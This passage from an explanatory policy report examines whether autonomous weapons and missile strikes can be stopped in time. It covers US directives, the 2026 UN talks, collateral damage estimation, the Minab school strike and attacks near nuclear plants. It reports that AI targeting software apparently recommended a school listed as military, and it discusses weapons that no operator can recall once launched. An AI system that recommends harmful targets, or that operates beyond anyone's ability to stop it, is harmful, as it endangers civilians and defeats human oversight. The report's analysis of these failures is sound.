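The rule works well when a truck drives out of the permitted area, because a drone chasing it must then break off or request approval. It gives less protection to a minibus that pulls up beside the truck, because the drone is still within its area and time limit and still diving at its commander's intended target. The drone has to break off only if someone set a further constraint beforehand, such as no civilian vehicles within 50 meters, and the software can detect a vehicle that close.

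Other parts of the directive bear more directly on what people can do.

| Provision | What it offers someone who wants to stop an attack | What it does not cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule on controls and displays | Clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off | A munition already in flight, which may carry on after the switch |
| "Governable" principle for military AI | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way | A weapon that works as designed while civilians arrive |
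| Definition of an operator-supervised weapon | The ability to end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs | Weapons built without that ability |
| Senior review | A check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | A specific check that a person can abort an attack under way |

The "governable" principle's provision for stopping a system applies only when the system shows "unintended behavior". When an operator sees the minibus, the drone is usually doing what its designers built it to do. On a broad reading, killing the passengers could count as an unintended consequence, but under the principle AI should also be able to detect and avoid such consequences. That reading would again rely on the software rather than the operator.

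The Pentagon's strongest wording on stopping is in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Operators must be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" in time to prevent unacceptable damage, even after a failure. But the definition doesn't require anyone to build such a weapon. The Pentagon can field an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop, as long as three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding.

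The directive does give designers a reason to include a stop control. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks don't need the senior review if they fire at equipment and not people. If the operator can't end engagements, the same weapon has to pass both stages of the review. The strength of this incentive depends on how demanding the reviews are, which outsiders can't easily judge. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons go through the process.

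Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review, including fire-and-forget missiles that nobody can call back. For these, the directive relies on tactics that make the missile's seeker likely to find only targets a person has selected. A weapons program can therefore avoid the review by having a person choose the target at the start, even if that person cannot stop the attack afterwards.

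### What the directive leaves open

The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the types of target. The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a ship's Phalanx gun, which has seconds to react, and a drone that can circle for half an hour, but it leaves open whether a particular drone needs an abort function. Officials must decide that for each weapon, and they do so mostly out of public view.

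The directive also requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it states that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable for an army that has to win battles, but it lets designers build a drone that continues its attack in doubtful cases if the overall rate of mistakes looks acceptable.

Testing requirements partly make up for these gaps. The directive requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. If a drone has an abort function, honest testing under this standard would show how often the function works when an enemy is jamming the link. Before fielding a weapon that needs the senior review, officials must also verify that the military can reprogram it quickly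 enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming could keep a drone that hit a bus from hitting another one later, but it wouldn't stop the first attack.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the general design rules, so a weapon that skipped the review would still have to end an engagement it could not complete as intended. But senior officials verify this during the review, so a waiver could mean that nobody outside the program checks.

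### The order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo asking the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. The memo left Directive 3000.09 in force, so weapons still had to end engagements that exceeded their limits.

On June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI, and it criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". But it also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

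Controllability matters most here. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit for that action, so it covers both an operator who breaks off a drone's dive and an engineer who changes the software a week after the drone has hit a bus. The monitoring requirement could prove stricter, because nobody can watch how a drone operates if it has no outside communications.

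The updated directive must also ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This phrase could support a requirement that weapons obey a commander's abort order, since a weapon that ignored one would seem to violate the chain of command. The memorandum does not explicitly require this, and its separate clause about control bars companies from keeping the power to disable AI that the military depends on.

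The deadline was September 3, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what a new version would require about stopping an attack. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so part of the policy may never become public. For now, the 2023 directive is the better guide to the US rules, though it may not last.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a June 12 letter obtained by DefenseScoop, he asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had adequately analyzed the risks to its own troops. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing permission to use their bases or airspace. He added that an enemy could deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. That argument may persuade people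 in the Pentagon who are less convinced by humanitarian appeals.

The current directive requires that the weapon be able to end an engagement itself and that trained operators be able to deactivate its functions, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can end any attack at any moment. Gallego was therefore somewhat generous in crediting it with procedures ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". The new version would leave the same gap even if it kept all the current wording on termination.

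Congress could require by law that autonomous weapons can be stopped. A law would be much harder to undo than a directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote. The Senate committee's 2026 defense bill included provisions on intervention, termination and fail-safes, but such provisions take effect only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

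Britain's 2022 policy on defense AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American policy, it leaves open whether people supervise the weapon in real time or set limits in advance. A British drone with a tight search area could therefore, in principle, satisfy the policy even if it had no receiver to receive an order to abort.

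NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, closely follows the Pentagon's equivalent principle and calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. Like the Pentagon's, it does not cover a weapon that behaves as intended while the situation around it changes. The principles are political commitments, and they set no penalty for a member that buys a weapon nobody can stop.

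In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it gave five characteristics: they are lethal, work without human control throughout their task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Readers of the paper usually assume that a weapon must have all five to count. If so, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch, even if the switch rarely worked in combat.

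Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new limits. He called human control an important element in complying with the law of war, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control for itself.

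That position is compatible with the drones Russia has reportedly used in Ukraine. Nobody can call off a V2U that has no modem, but Russia could describe the map area and target types loaded before launch as its method of control. No outside body could contradict that claim, because Russia's approach includes no common standard to apply.

### What the UN draft asked for

The UN talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept updating a draft of what a future agreement might contain.

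The December 18 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), covers stopping in a single line. Under that line, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself.

Because of the "and/or", a drone with no receiver would pass if it destroyed itself after 20 minutes, even though no person could stop it before then. The ICRC's position is stricter because it accepts self-destruction only as a fallback.

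"Timely" is also undefined, so a country could call either 3 seconds or 10 seconds timely in the earlier example. The operator had to send an order to the slow munition at least 3 seconds before impact, but an operator who had just seen the minibus needed 10 seconds.

Other measures in the December draft would keep human judgment relevant after launch. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, which would rule out the behavior attributed to the V2Us that left their planned mission in May 2025. States should also provide displays that operators can understand and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft does not require a person to watch an attack from start to finish.

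Almost all of these measures use "should", and an opening note says that nothing was agreed until everything was. The deactivation line still mattered because, if the group adopted it, states that wanted a treaty could cite a sentence about stopping weapons that the United States, Russia and China had all accepted.

### The last week in Geneva

The deactivation measure was still in the draft on September 1, 2026, the second day of the final session. In a statement to the session that day, published by Human Rights Watch as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed the ability to deactivate or neutralize a weapon among the points that states should keep. She also asked them to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

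The December draft had "human judgement and control", but by the end of the session delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". The new word order no longer requires control to be human, so a state could argue that a timer or a geographic limit in the software supplies the control, and that a commander supplied the judgment before launch.

On September 3, the chair circulated a revised text and explained his changes, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The largest change was the removal of a paragraph. Under the corresponding paragraph in the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, with an exception for training and countermeasures.

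In den Bosch could not find an acceptable verb. Some delegations refused "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the choice to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the outcome.

The deleted paragraph did not mention abort functions, but it would have applied when designers decide whether to include them. Rules on use apply only once a commander wants to launch a weapon, and by then the army may already own thousands of drones that it cannot recall.

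Most delegations that spoke that day were ready to accept the revised text. Switzerland called it the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said any more dilution would be "untenable". The United States thanked the chair for balancing the different views and said the remaining work was mainly a technical matter of stating the law correctly. That evening, delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal talks that have no public transcript.

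#### What happened on the final night

American and Russian diplomats then heavily revised the text during the last 15 hours, according to a report relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. They reportedly also deleted a requirement that these weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) adds that references to ethics and to human review of targets selected by AI were removed.

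Both articles appear to rest on the same report, which cites anonymous sources, so they don't confirm each other. But Austria's public complaint supports part of their account. At the preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations, which he did not name, had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The reported cuts also match a passage in the December draft that called for a human to assess legal obligations and for due regard to ethical considerations.

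A more charitable explanation is that the United States wanted the text to state existing law exactly. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms in the passage on understanding a weapon's effects as agreed terms in the law of war, which would be reason enough to strike them out. Whatever the motive, the effect is the same, and it matters for stopping an attack because operators have to predict what a weapon will do next before they can decide to intervene. When nobody can intervene, the commander's prediction before launch is the only protection left.

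The states that had warned against further cuts accepted the result anyway. Deciding by consensus favors the states that mind failure least. Russia saw no need for new rules and would have lost little if the talks had collapsed, while Austria and Brazil would have lost three years of work.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The chair later said the report includes a requirement for control and human judgment, measures for exercising them, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. When he went through his main changes on September 3, he did not mention dropping the deactivation measure. But the paragraphs on human control were still under negotiation that night, so the final wording on deactivation may differ from the drafts. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted text as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

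Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report from the talks did not fully reflect their progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

#### Does an off switch take a weapon out of the rules?

The group also settled on a working description of the weapons it was discussing, which was fairly favorable to supporters of regulation. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that a system should be judged by what it "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function, according to a United Nations transcript of September 4.

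The description therefore seems to cover a Patriot battery, even though its crew can retake control. Under China's five characteristics, the battery would fall outside the banned category because the crew can stop it. The group's approach is better suited to rules about stopping weapons, because if an off switch exempted a weapon from the rules, those rules could not require the switch to work.

The description excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets, such as a formation that military personnel have identified. It includes a weapon that is given only a category, such as enemy tanks, and picks the individual tanks itself. The Pentagon draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and both distinctions are hard to apply when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

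### Turkey's reading and the problem of air defense

Turkey joined the consensus but first read out its interpretation of the text. It said the text creates no new legal obligations, and that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and don't require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also said the limits on changing a mission allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorized, including for self-protection.

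Turkey is right about the text's legal status. France and Portugal, which supported the text much more enthusiastically, also told the group that they were not negotiating a treaty. A statement like Turkey's doesn't bind other countries, but it will make it harder to claim later that the report proves a general legal duty to ensure that weapons can be stopped.

Turkey's point about constant control is narrow. A state could accept that nobody has to control a weapon at every moment and still insist that somebody be able to end the attack. This is why the December wording on deactivation was compatible with Turkey's reading.

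The more serious objection to a duty to intervene comes from air defense. A crew with six seconds to react to a fast drone can't assess each interception, so requiring this would effectively ban the defense. This objection applies only to a rule about individual engagements, because the crew can still switch off the automatic mode after a first mistake, before the system fires at the next aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew had almost five minutes to use such a control.

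US policy shows that governments can draw this distinction. The Pentagon exempts defenses against sudden and very large attacks from its senior review only if an operator supervises them, so it expects people to be able to end engagements even when time is shortest. A treaty could similarly require a working way to shut down every autonomous weapon, but require a way to abort individual attacks only where the weapon is slow enough to allow it. A loitering munition would have to meet both requirements.

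One delegation at the September session gave a different reason for keeping human control in the text, according to a United Nations transcript. It said investigators need to know who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon results in a violation. A duty to provide an abort function would help by putting a particular person in a position to act, but it could also put the blame on an operator who had two seconds to abort.

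### What the Review Conference decided

The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, a day past its planned end. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

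JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the conference, which decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

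The conference instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Once it is drafted, states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticized the decision as diluted.

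Switzerland has a point, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument and its new one is to work out the instrument itself. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the open disputes, and the new mandate leaves the biggest one, whether the rules will be legally binding, until the end. Negotiators will also find it hard to write a precise rule on deactivation without knowing its legal force, because a government may accept strict wording in a voluntary document that it would contest in a treaty.

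Until at least the end of 2028, each country that builds or buys an autonomous weapon will still decide whether the weapon can be stopped. A binding protocol after that would apply only to states that chose to join, and because adoption requires consensus, countries already using such weapons can block any text that would require them to change.

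## How is the danger to civilians judged before and during a strike?

Being able to stop a weapon protects civilians only if someone learns in time that they are in danger. US forces mostly assess this danger before launch by making a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a planned strike would cause. The fullest public guide to the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). According to Defense Daily, its successor is classified, so some details may have changed.

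### How the estimate works

The method starts with five questions. Has somebody positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected sites within reach of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, spare them and still achieve the aim? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

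An analyst marks the target on an image and draws a hazard area around it, which is larger for bigger and less accurate weapons. If the area contains no homes, shops or other civilian sites, the result is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analysis moves to the next level, which uses more detail and puts more restrictions on the attack.

| Level | What the analyst does | What a "low" result requires of the attack |
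| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks what the target is used for and searches an area large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Repeats the search with an area for guided weapons | A guided weapon |
| 3 | Uses the area for one particular weapon and fuze | That weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Considers how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | Usually, a warhead that bursts underground or inside the target building |
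| 5 | Estimates the number of civilian casualties | A number within the limit set for the operation |

An attack rated "low" can still seriously wound people. At the first three levels, which all get this rating, a person standing in the open at the edge of the hazard area has just under a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If 30 people stood there, the attack could seriously wound up to three of them on average.

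At Level 5, the analyst takes the floor area of each affected building and multiplies it by the number of people expected per 1,000 square feet at that time of day. A casualty factor then gives the share of those people likely to be hurt or killed. The occupancy figures come from regional tables, unless somebody has better information about a building.

Planners can lower the estimated danger to civilians by moving the aim point or by having the weapon approach from a direction that throws fragments away from a house. If that direction proves impractical at the last moment, aborting the mission is one of the options in the manual.

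### Who has to approve the strike

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, the rules of engagement for each operation set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. Strikes with estimates above the cutoff went to a special review for sensitive targets, unless the rules had delegated the decision. With a cutoff of five, for example, a local commander might approve a strike expected to cause four casualties but would have to send one expected to cause six up the chain of command. The manual does not specify the cutoff or the rank of the approving commander, because the president or the defense secretary normally sets the thresholds for each operation.

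The military dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to a second Defense Daily article. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such a number makes people discuss what is acceptable. A cutoff can seem to permit any strike below it, but without one, it is less clear when a commander has to ask someone else.

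*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who say that the Trump administration lowered the authorization level for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In 2025, the administration ended a program that called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack.

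The estimate covers only the expected harm, so whoever approves the strike must still weigh that harm against the military advantage to judge proportionality. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a military briefing, leaves that analysis to commanders. The 2015 manual adds that an estimate should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. This guidance can't override the legal duty to cancel a disproportionate attack, but it could make an officer more reluctant to stop a strike when a high estimate is the only reason to do so.

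### What the estimate leaves out

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, the estimate of civilian harm excludes people in passing cars, pedestrians and anyone else whose presence planners can't predict with reasonable certainty, such as the passengers of a minibus that pulls up beside a targeted truck. The estimate also assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out secondary explosions, which matter a great deal if the truck is carrying rockets.

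The manual calls estimates "perishable". If the analyst has no imagery less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the additional risk, but the strike can still go ahead, even though a warehouse can become a shelter in much less time. In urgent cases, a controller on the ground or an aircrew can make a quick estimate and usually report it by voice. The manual describes this as a degraded version of the method.

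The most dangerous omission is that the analyst doesn't check whether the target was identified correctly, only that somebody else has identified it. A footnote in the manual states that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the analyst may carefully assess the risk to people in the shop next door but count nobody inside the school as a civilian.

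No public figures seem to compare the estimated harm from each strike with the harm found afterwards. A 2018 study found that nobody had ever calibrated the method with real-world data, according to Defense Daily. So nobody outside the military can tell whether an estimate of five deaths usually means two or twenty. Calibration could help commanders as well as civilians, because it might show that the method overestimates harm in some kinds of strike and rules out attacks unnecessarily.

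Calibration would need reliable counts of the dead, which take time even when a strike gets worldwide attention. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, officials first reported 168 deaths and later 156. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) initially confirmed 152 and now has 157 names.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The monitoring group Airwars lists 157 victims, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The school was next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's military.

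The missiles probably hit what they were aimed at. Human Rights Watch concluded that accurate guided munitions, not stray ones, hit the area. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on the antiwar site Antiwar.com, says a UN fact-finding mission also rejected the idea that an attack on the base had hit the school by accident. NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a US war crime, that of launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding is compatible with planners choosing the building deliberately while believing it was military.

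The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Associated Press (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

The best account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to a partisan newsletter's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials blame flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian harm team at the command running the war went from ten people to one. Intelligence on the base may have been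 neglected before those cuts, since The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy, which used the base, had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The role of AI is less clear. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software from the company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision.

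These statements could all be true. Software that works as designed will recommend a school as a target if its records list the building as military, and a person working from the same records may approve the strike.

The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but they are not public. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

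### Who could have known enough to abort?

The people who prepared the target file had the best chance of identifying the school. It had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. If the military could tell almost immediately after the strike that it had hit a school site, somebody could presumably have made the same check before launch. But an analyst needs a reason to search for a building that the database already labels.

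The commander who approved the strike could have asked how old the images were, but with so many other targets to approve, this would have been easy to skip. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace suggests that few targets were checked again that day, though it doesn't show how long anyone had for each one, because planners had probably prepared many of them in advance and many teams would have worked at once.

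The missile's controllers may have been able to stop it. Several accounts identify the weapons as Tomahawks, and controllers can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight. But they would have needed a reason to doubt the coordinates.

People in Minab knew that the building was full of children. The school had announced that it was closing, and many parents told reporters that the notice came 30 minutes or less before the strike. A Tomahawk flies about 450 kilometers in 30 minutes, so a missile with a working link to its operators may already have been on its way while teachers were calling parents. The teachers had no way to reach those operators.

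The second missile in the Minab strike hit less than a minute after the first, according to a teacher who survived. Somebody would have had to see the first explosion, realize that the building was a school and divert the second missile within that minute to save the people still alive inside. An abort function would probably not have prevented the strike unless somebody had first corrected the target file.

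### An estimate that changes in the last minute

The abort function is more useful when the target is correct but its surroundings change. In an invented example, a missile is flying toward a rocket store, and a 4,000-square-foot community hall lies inside the hazard area.

An hour before impact, the analyst expects one person per 1,000 square feet, which means four people in the hall. With a casualty factor of 25 percent, the estimate is one casualty. The local commander may approve strikes with an estimate of up to five casualties, and approves the strike. One minute before impact, two buses stop outside and 80 people walk into the hall, which brings the total to 84 people and the estimate to 21 casualties.

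The local commander no longer has the authority to approve this strike. Somebody more senior might, but explaining the situation would take time.

| Step | Time left |
| --- | --- |
| The buses arrive | 60 s |
| A drone crew watching the area notices that the passengers are entering the hall (15 s) | 45 s |
| The crew warns the officer running the strike (10 s) | 35 s |
| The officer connects the hall with the missile and orders an abort (10 s) | 25 s |
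| The missile's controller sends it a new destination (5 s) | 20 s |
| The missile turns far enough away (5 s) | 15 s |

The hall survives with 15 seconds to spare, which a call to a superior could easily use up.

The sequence also depends on information that different people hold. The drone crew can see the passengers but may not know that a missile is coming, or that the hall is close enough to put them at risk. The analyst knows that the estimate assumed four people but may have moved on to another target. The officer can stop the strike but isn't watching the hall.

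The analyst can solve most of this an hour earlier by working backwards. At 25 percent, five casualties correspond to 20 people in the hall. The strike order could therefore require the drone crew to call an abort if they see more than 20 people there. Nobody would have to redo the estimate in the last minute, and the crew would know what to look for and whom to tell. This fits the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, under which a refined casualty estimate stays valid only while somebody keeps the target's identification and the information about people's daily movements up to date.

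Telling a crew to watch for civilians near a military building might not have worked at Minab, because the crew could still have assumed that the building itself was military.

### What software could add

The manual allows analysts to work with or without an automated tool, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) course syllabus from August apparently lists such a tool alongside the casualty worksheet. More capable software could recalculate the estimate whenever a camera shows people entering a building, and warn the officer when the estimate exceeds the limit. It could also compare every target with maps, websites and recent images, a check that might have saved the school.

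*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a reasonable use of AI if the software searches for evidence against a target. If it consults the same outdated records, it will repeat the mistake and make the target look more certain. Critics at a Washington hearing in September also warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

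There appear to be no published tests of how accurate automated estimates are, or of how often the software catches a mislabeled building. A useful test would run the software on past strikes, using only the information available at the time, and compare its results with what investigators later found on the ground.

The test would also have to count false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and the software catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the military targets, analysts would have about 54 targets to recheck. At ten minutes each, that would take nine hours. Identifying four schools or clinics is well worth that time, but the command must still employ enough people to do the rechecking.

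## What changes when a strike could release radiation?

An ordinary damage estimate covers the people within reach of a weapon's blast and fragments. If the blast damages a nuclear power plant, people hundreds of kilometers downwind may also be in danger, and some may fall ill decades later. That gives attackers more reason to stop a doubtful strike, but a weapon that breaks off its attack near a reactor could still crash into it.

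Nuclear missiles raise a separate problem because the radioactive material is inside the weapon. Nobody can call such a missile back, and destroying it in flight could scatter plutonium.

### Which sites have special protection

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and so cause severe civilian losses. The same rule covers other military targets at or near these sites. Few other treaties deal specifically with attacks on nuclear facilities. VCDNP's *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022), a paper from a Vienna disarmament center, lists a 1996 treaty for Africa and a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan.

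A nuclear power plant loses its special protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A similar test applies to guns or radars near the plant. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release of radiation. Some states wanted complete immunity for nuclear plants during the treaty negotiations in the 1970s, but the proposal failed to win consensus, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

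These conditions lead to some odd results. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, and it has generated no electricity since that September, so it can't be supplying power to either army. If soldiers fire rockets from its grounds, the other side may be allowed to attack the launchers, but the reactors keep their protection. Chernobyl last produced electricity in 2000, so on a very literal reading it might not count as a generating station.

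Article 56 does not cover enrichment plants, research reactors or separate stores of used fuel. Another article on Völkerrechtsblog calls the protection "underinclusive" for this reason. The general rules on civilian objects, proportionality and precautions still apply to those sites. The omission of research reactors is probably the most worrying, because some are in large cities such as Tehran.

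The United States rejects Article 56 as a statement of general law. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, explained the objection in 1987. The ordinary rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against the value of the target, whereas Article 56 rules out an attack that could cause severe civilian losses, however valuable the target, unless one of the narrow exceptions applies. Britain and France joined the treaty but declared that they could not promise absolute protection to plants that help an enemy's war effort.

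Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty either, so Article 56 did not bind any of the three countries in the wars of 2025 and 2026. It does bind Russia and Ukraine. Customary law applies to all five countries, but it requires only particular care to avoid a release.

### What the inspectors measured

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has not reported a large release of radiation from any recent attack, but some of the attacks damaged equipment that helps prevent such a release.

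*Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022) calls Zaporizhzhia the largest nuclear power plant in Europe. In April 2024, drones struck the site, including the dome over one of its six reactors. The IAEA found no structural damage that threatened safety, and radiation stayed normal. The plant's electricity supply has been a more persistent worry, because pumps must keep cooling the fuel even after the reactors shut down. Fighting has repeatedly cut every outside power line, and in the autumn of 2025 the plant ran on emergency diesel generators for about a month.

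A drone with an explosive warhead pierced the steel shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor on February 14, 2025. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Fires smoldered in the shelter's insulation for about three weeks, while radiation outside remained normal. But in December 2025 the IAEA reported that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including the ability to confine radioactive material. A normal radiation reading the day after an attack is therefore weak evidence that a damaged shelter could contain a later accident.

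In June 2025, Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) reported normal radiation levels around the Gulf after the 12-day conflict. The agency relied on data from a 48-nation monitoring network, which would have detected an important release from a damaged power reactor. The network was much less suited to detecting contamination inside a building, and the agency had already warned that uranium compounds had probably spread within the Natanz plant.

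The closest calls in Iran came at Bushehr, the country's only operating nuclear power plant. On the evening of March 17, 2026, a projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor, according to World Nuclear News (*'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). The reactor was undamaged, and the IAEA gave no details of the projectile, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody could have stopped it. After a fourth incident on April 4, Iran told the agency that a fragment had killed a member of the plant's security staff and that shockwaves had affected a building, according to UN Geneva (2026). Radiation levels again did not rise.

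In July, after hostilities resumed, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the agency had seen strikes in the plant's vicinity but no direct attack on it, Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reports. The March strike landed a five-minute walk from the plant.

On May 17, 2026, a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed diesel backup power, according to a June statement by the IAEA (2026). A strike can therefore affect a plant's safety without hitting the reactor building. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi likewise warned that ordinary-looking auxiliary buildings at Bushehr may contain vital safety equipment.

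### Why a reactor is more dangerous than an enrichment hall

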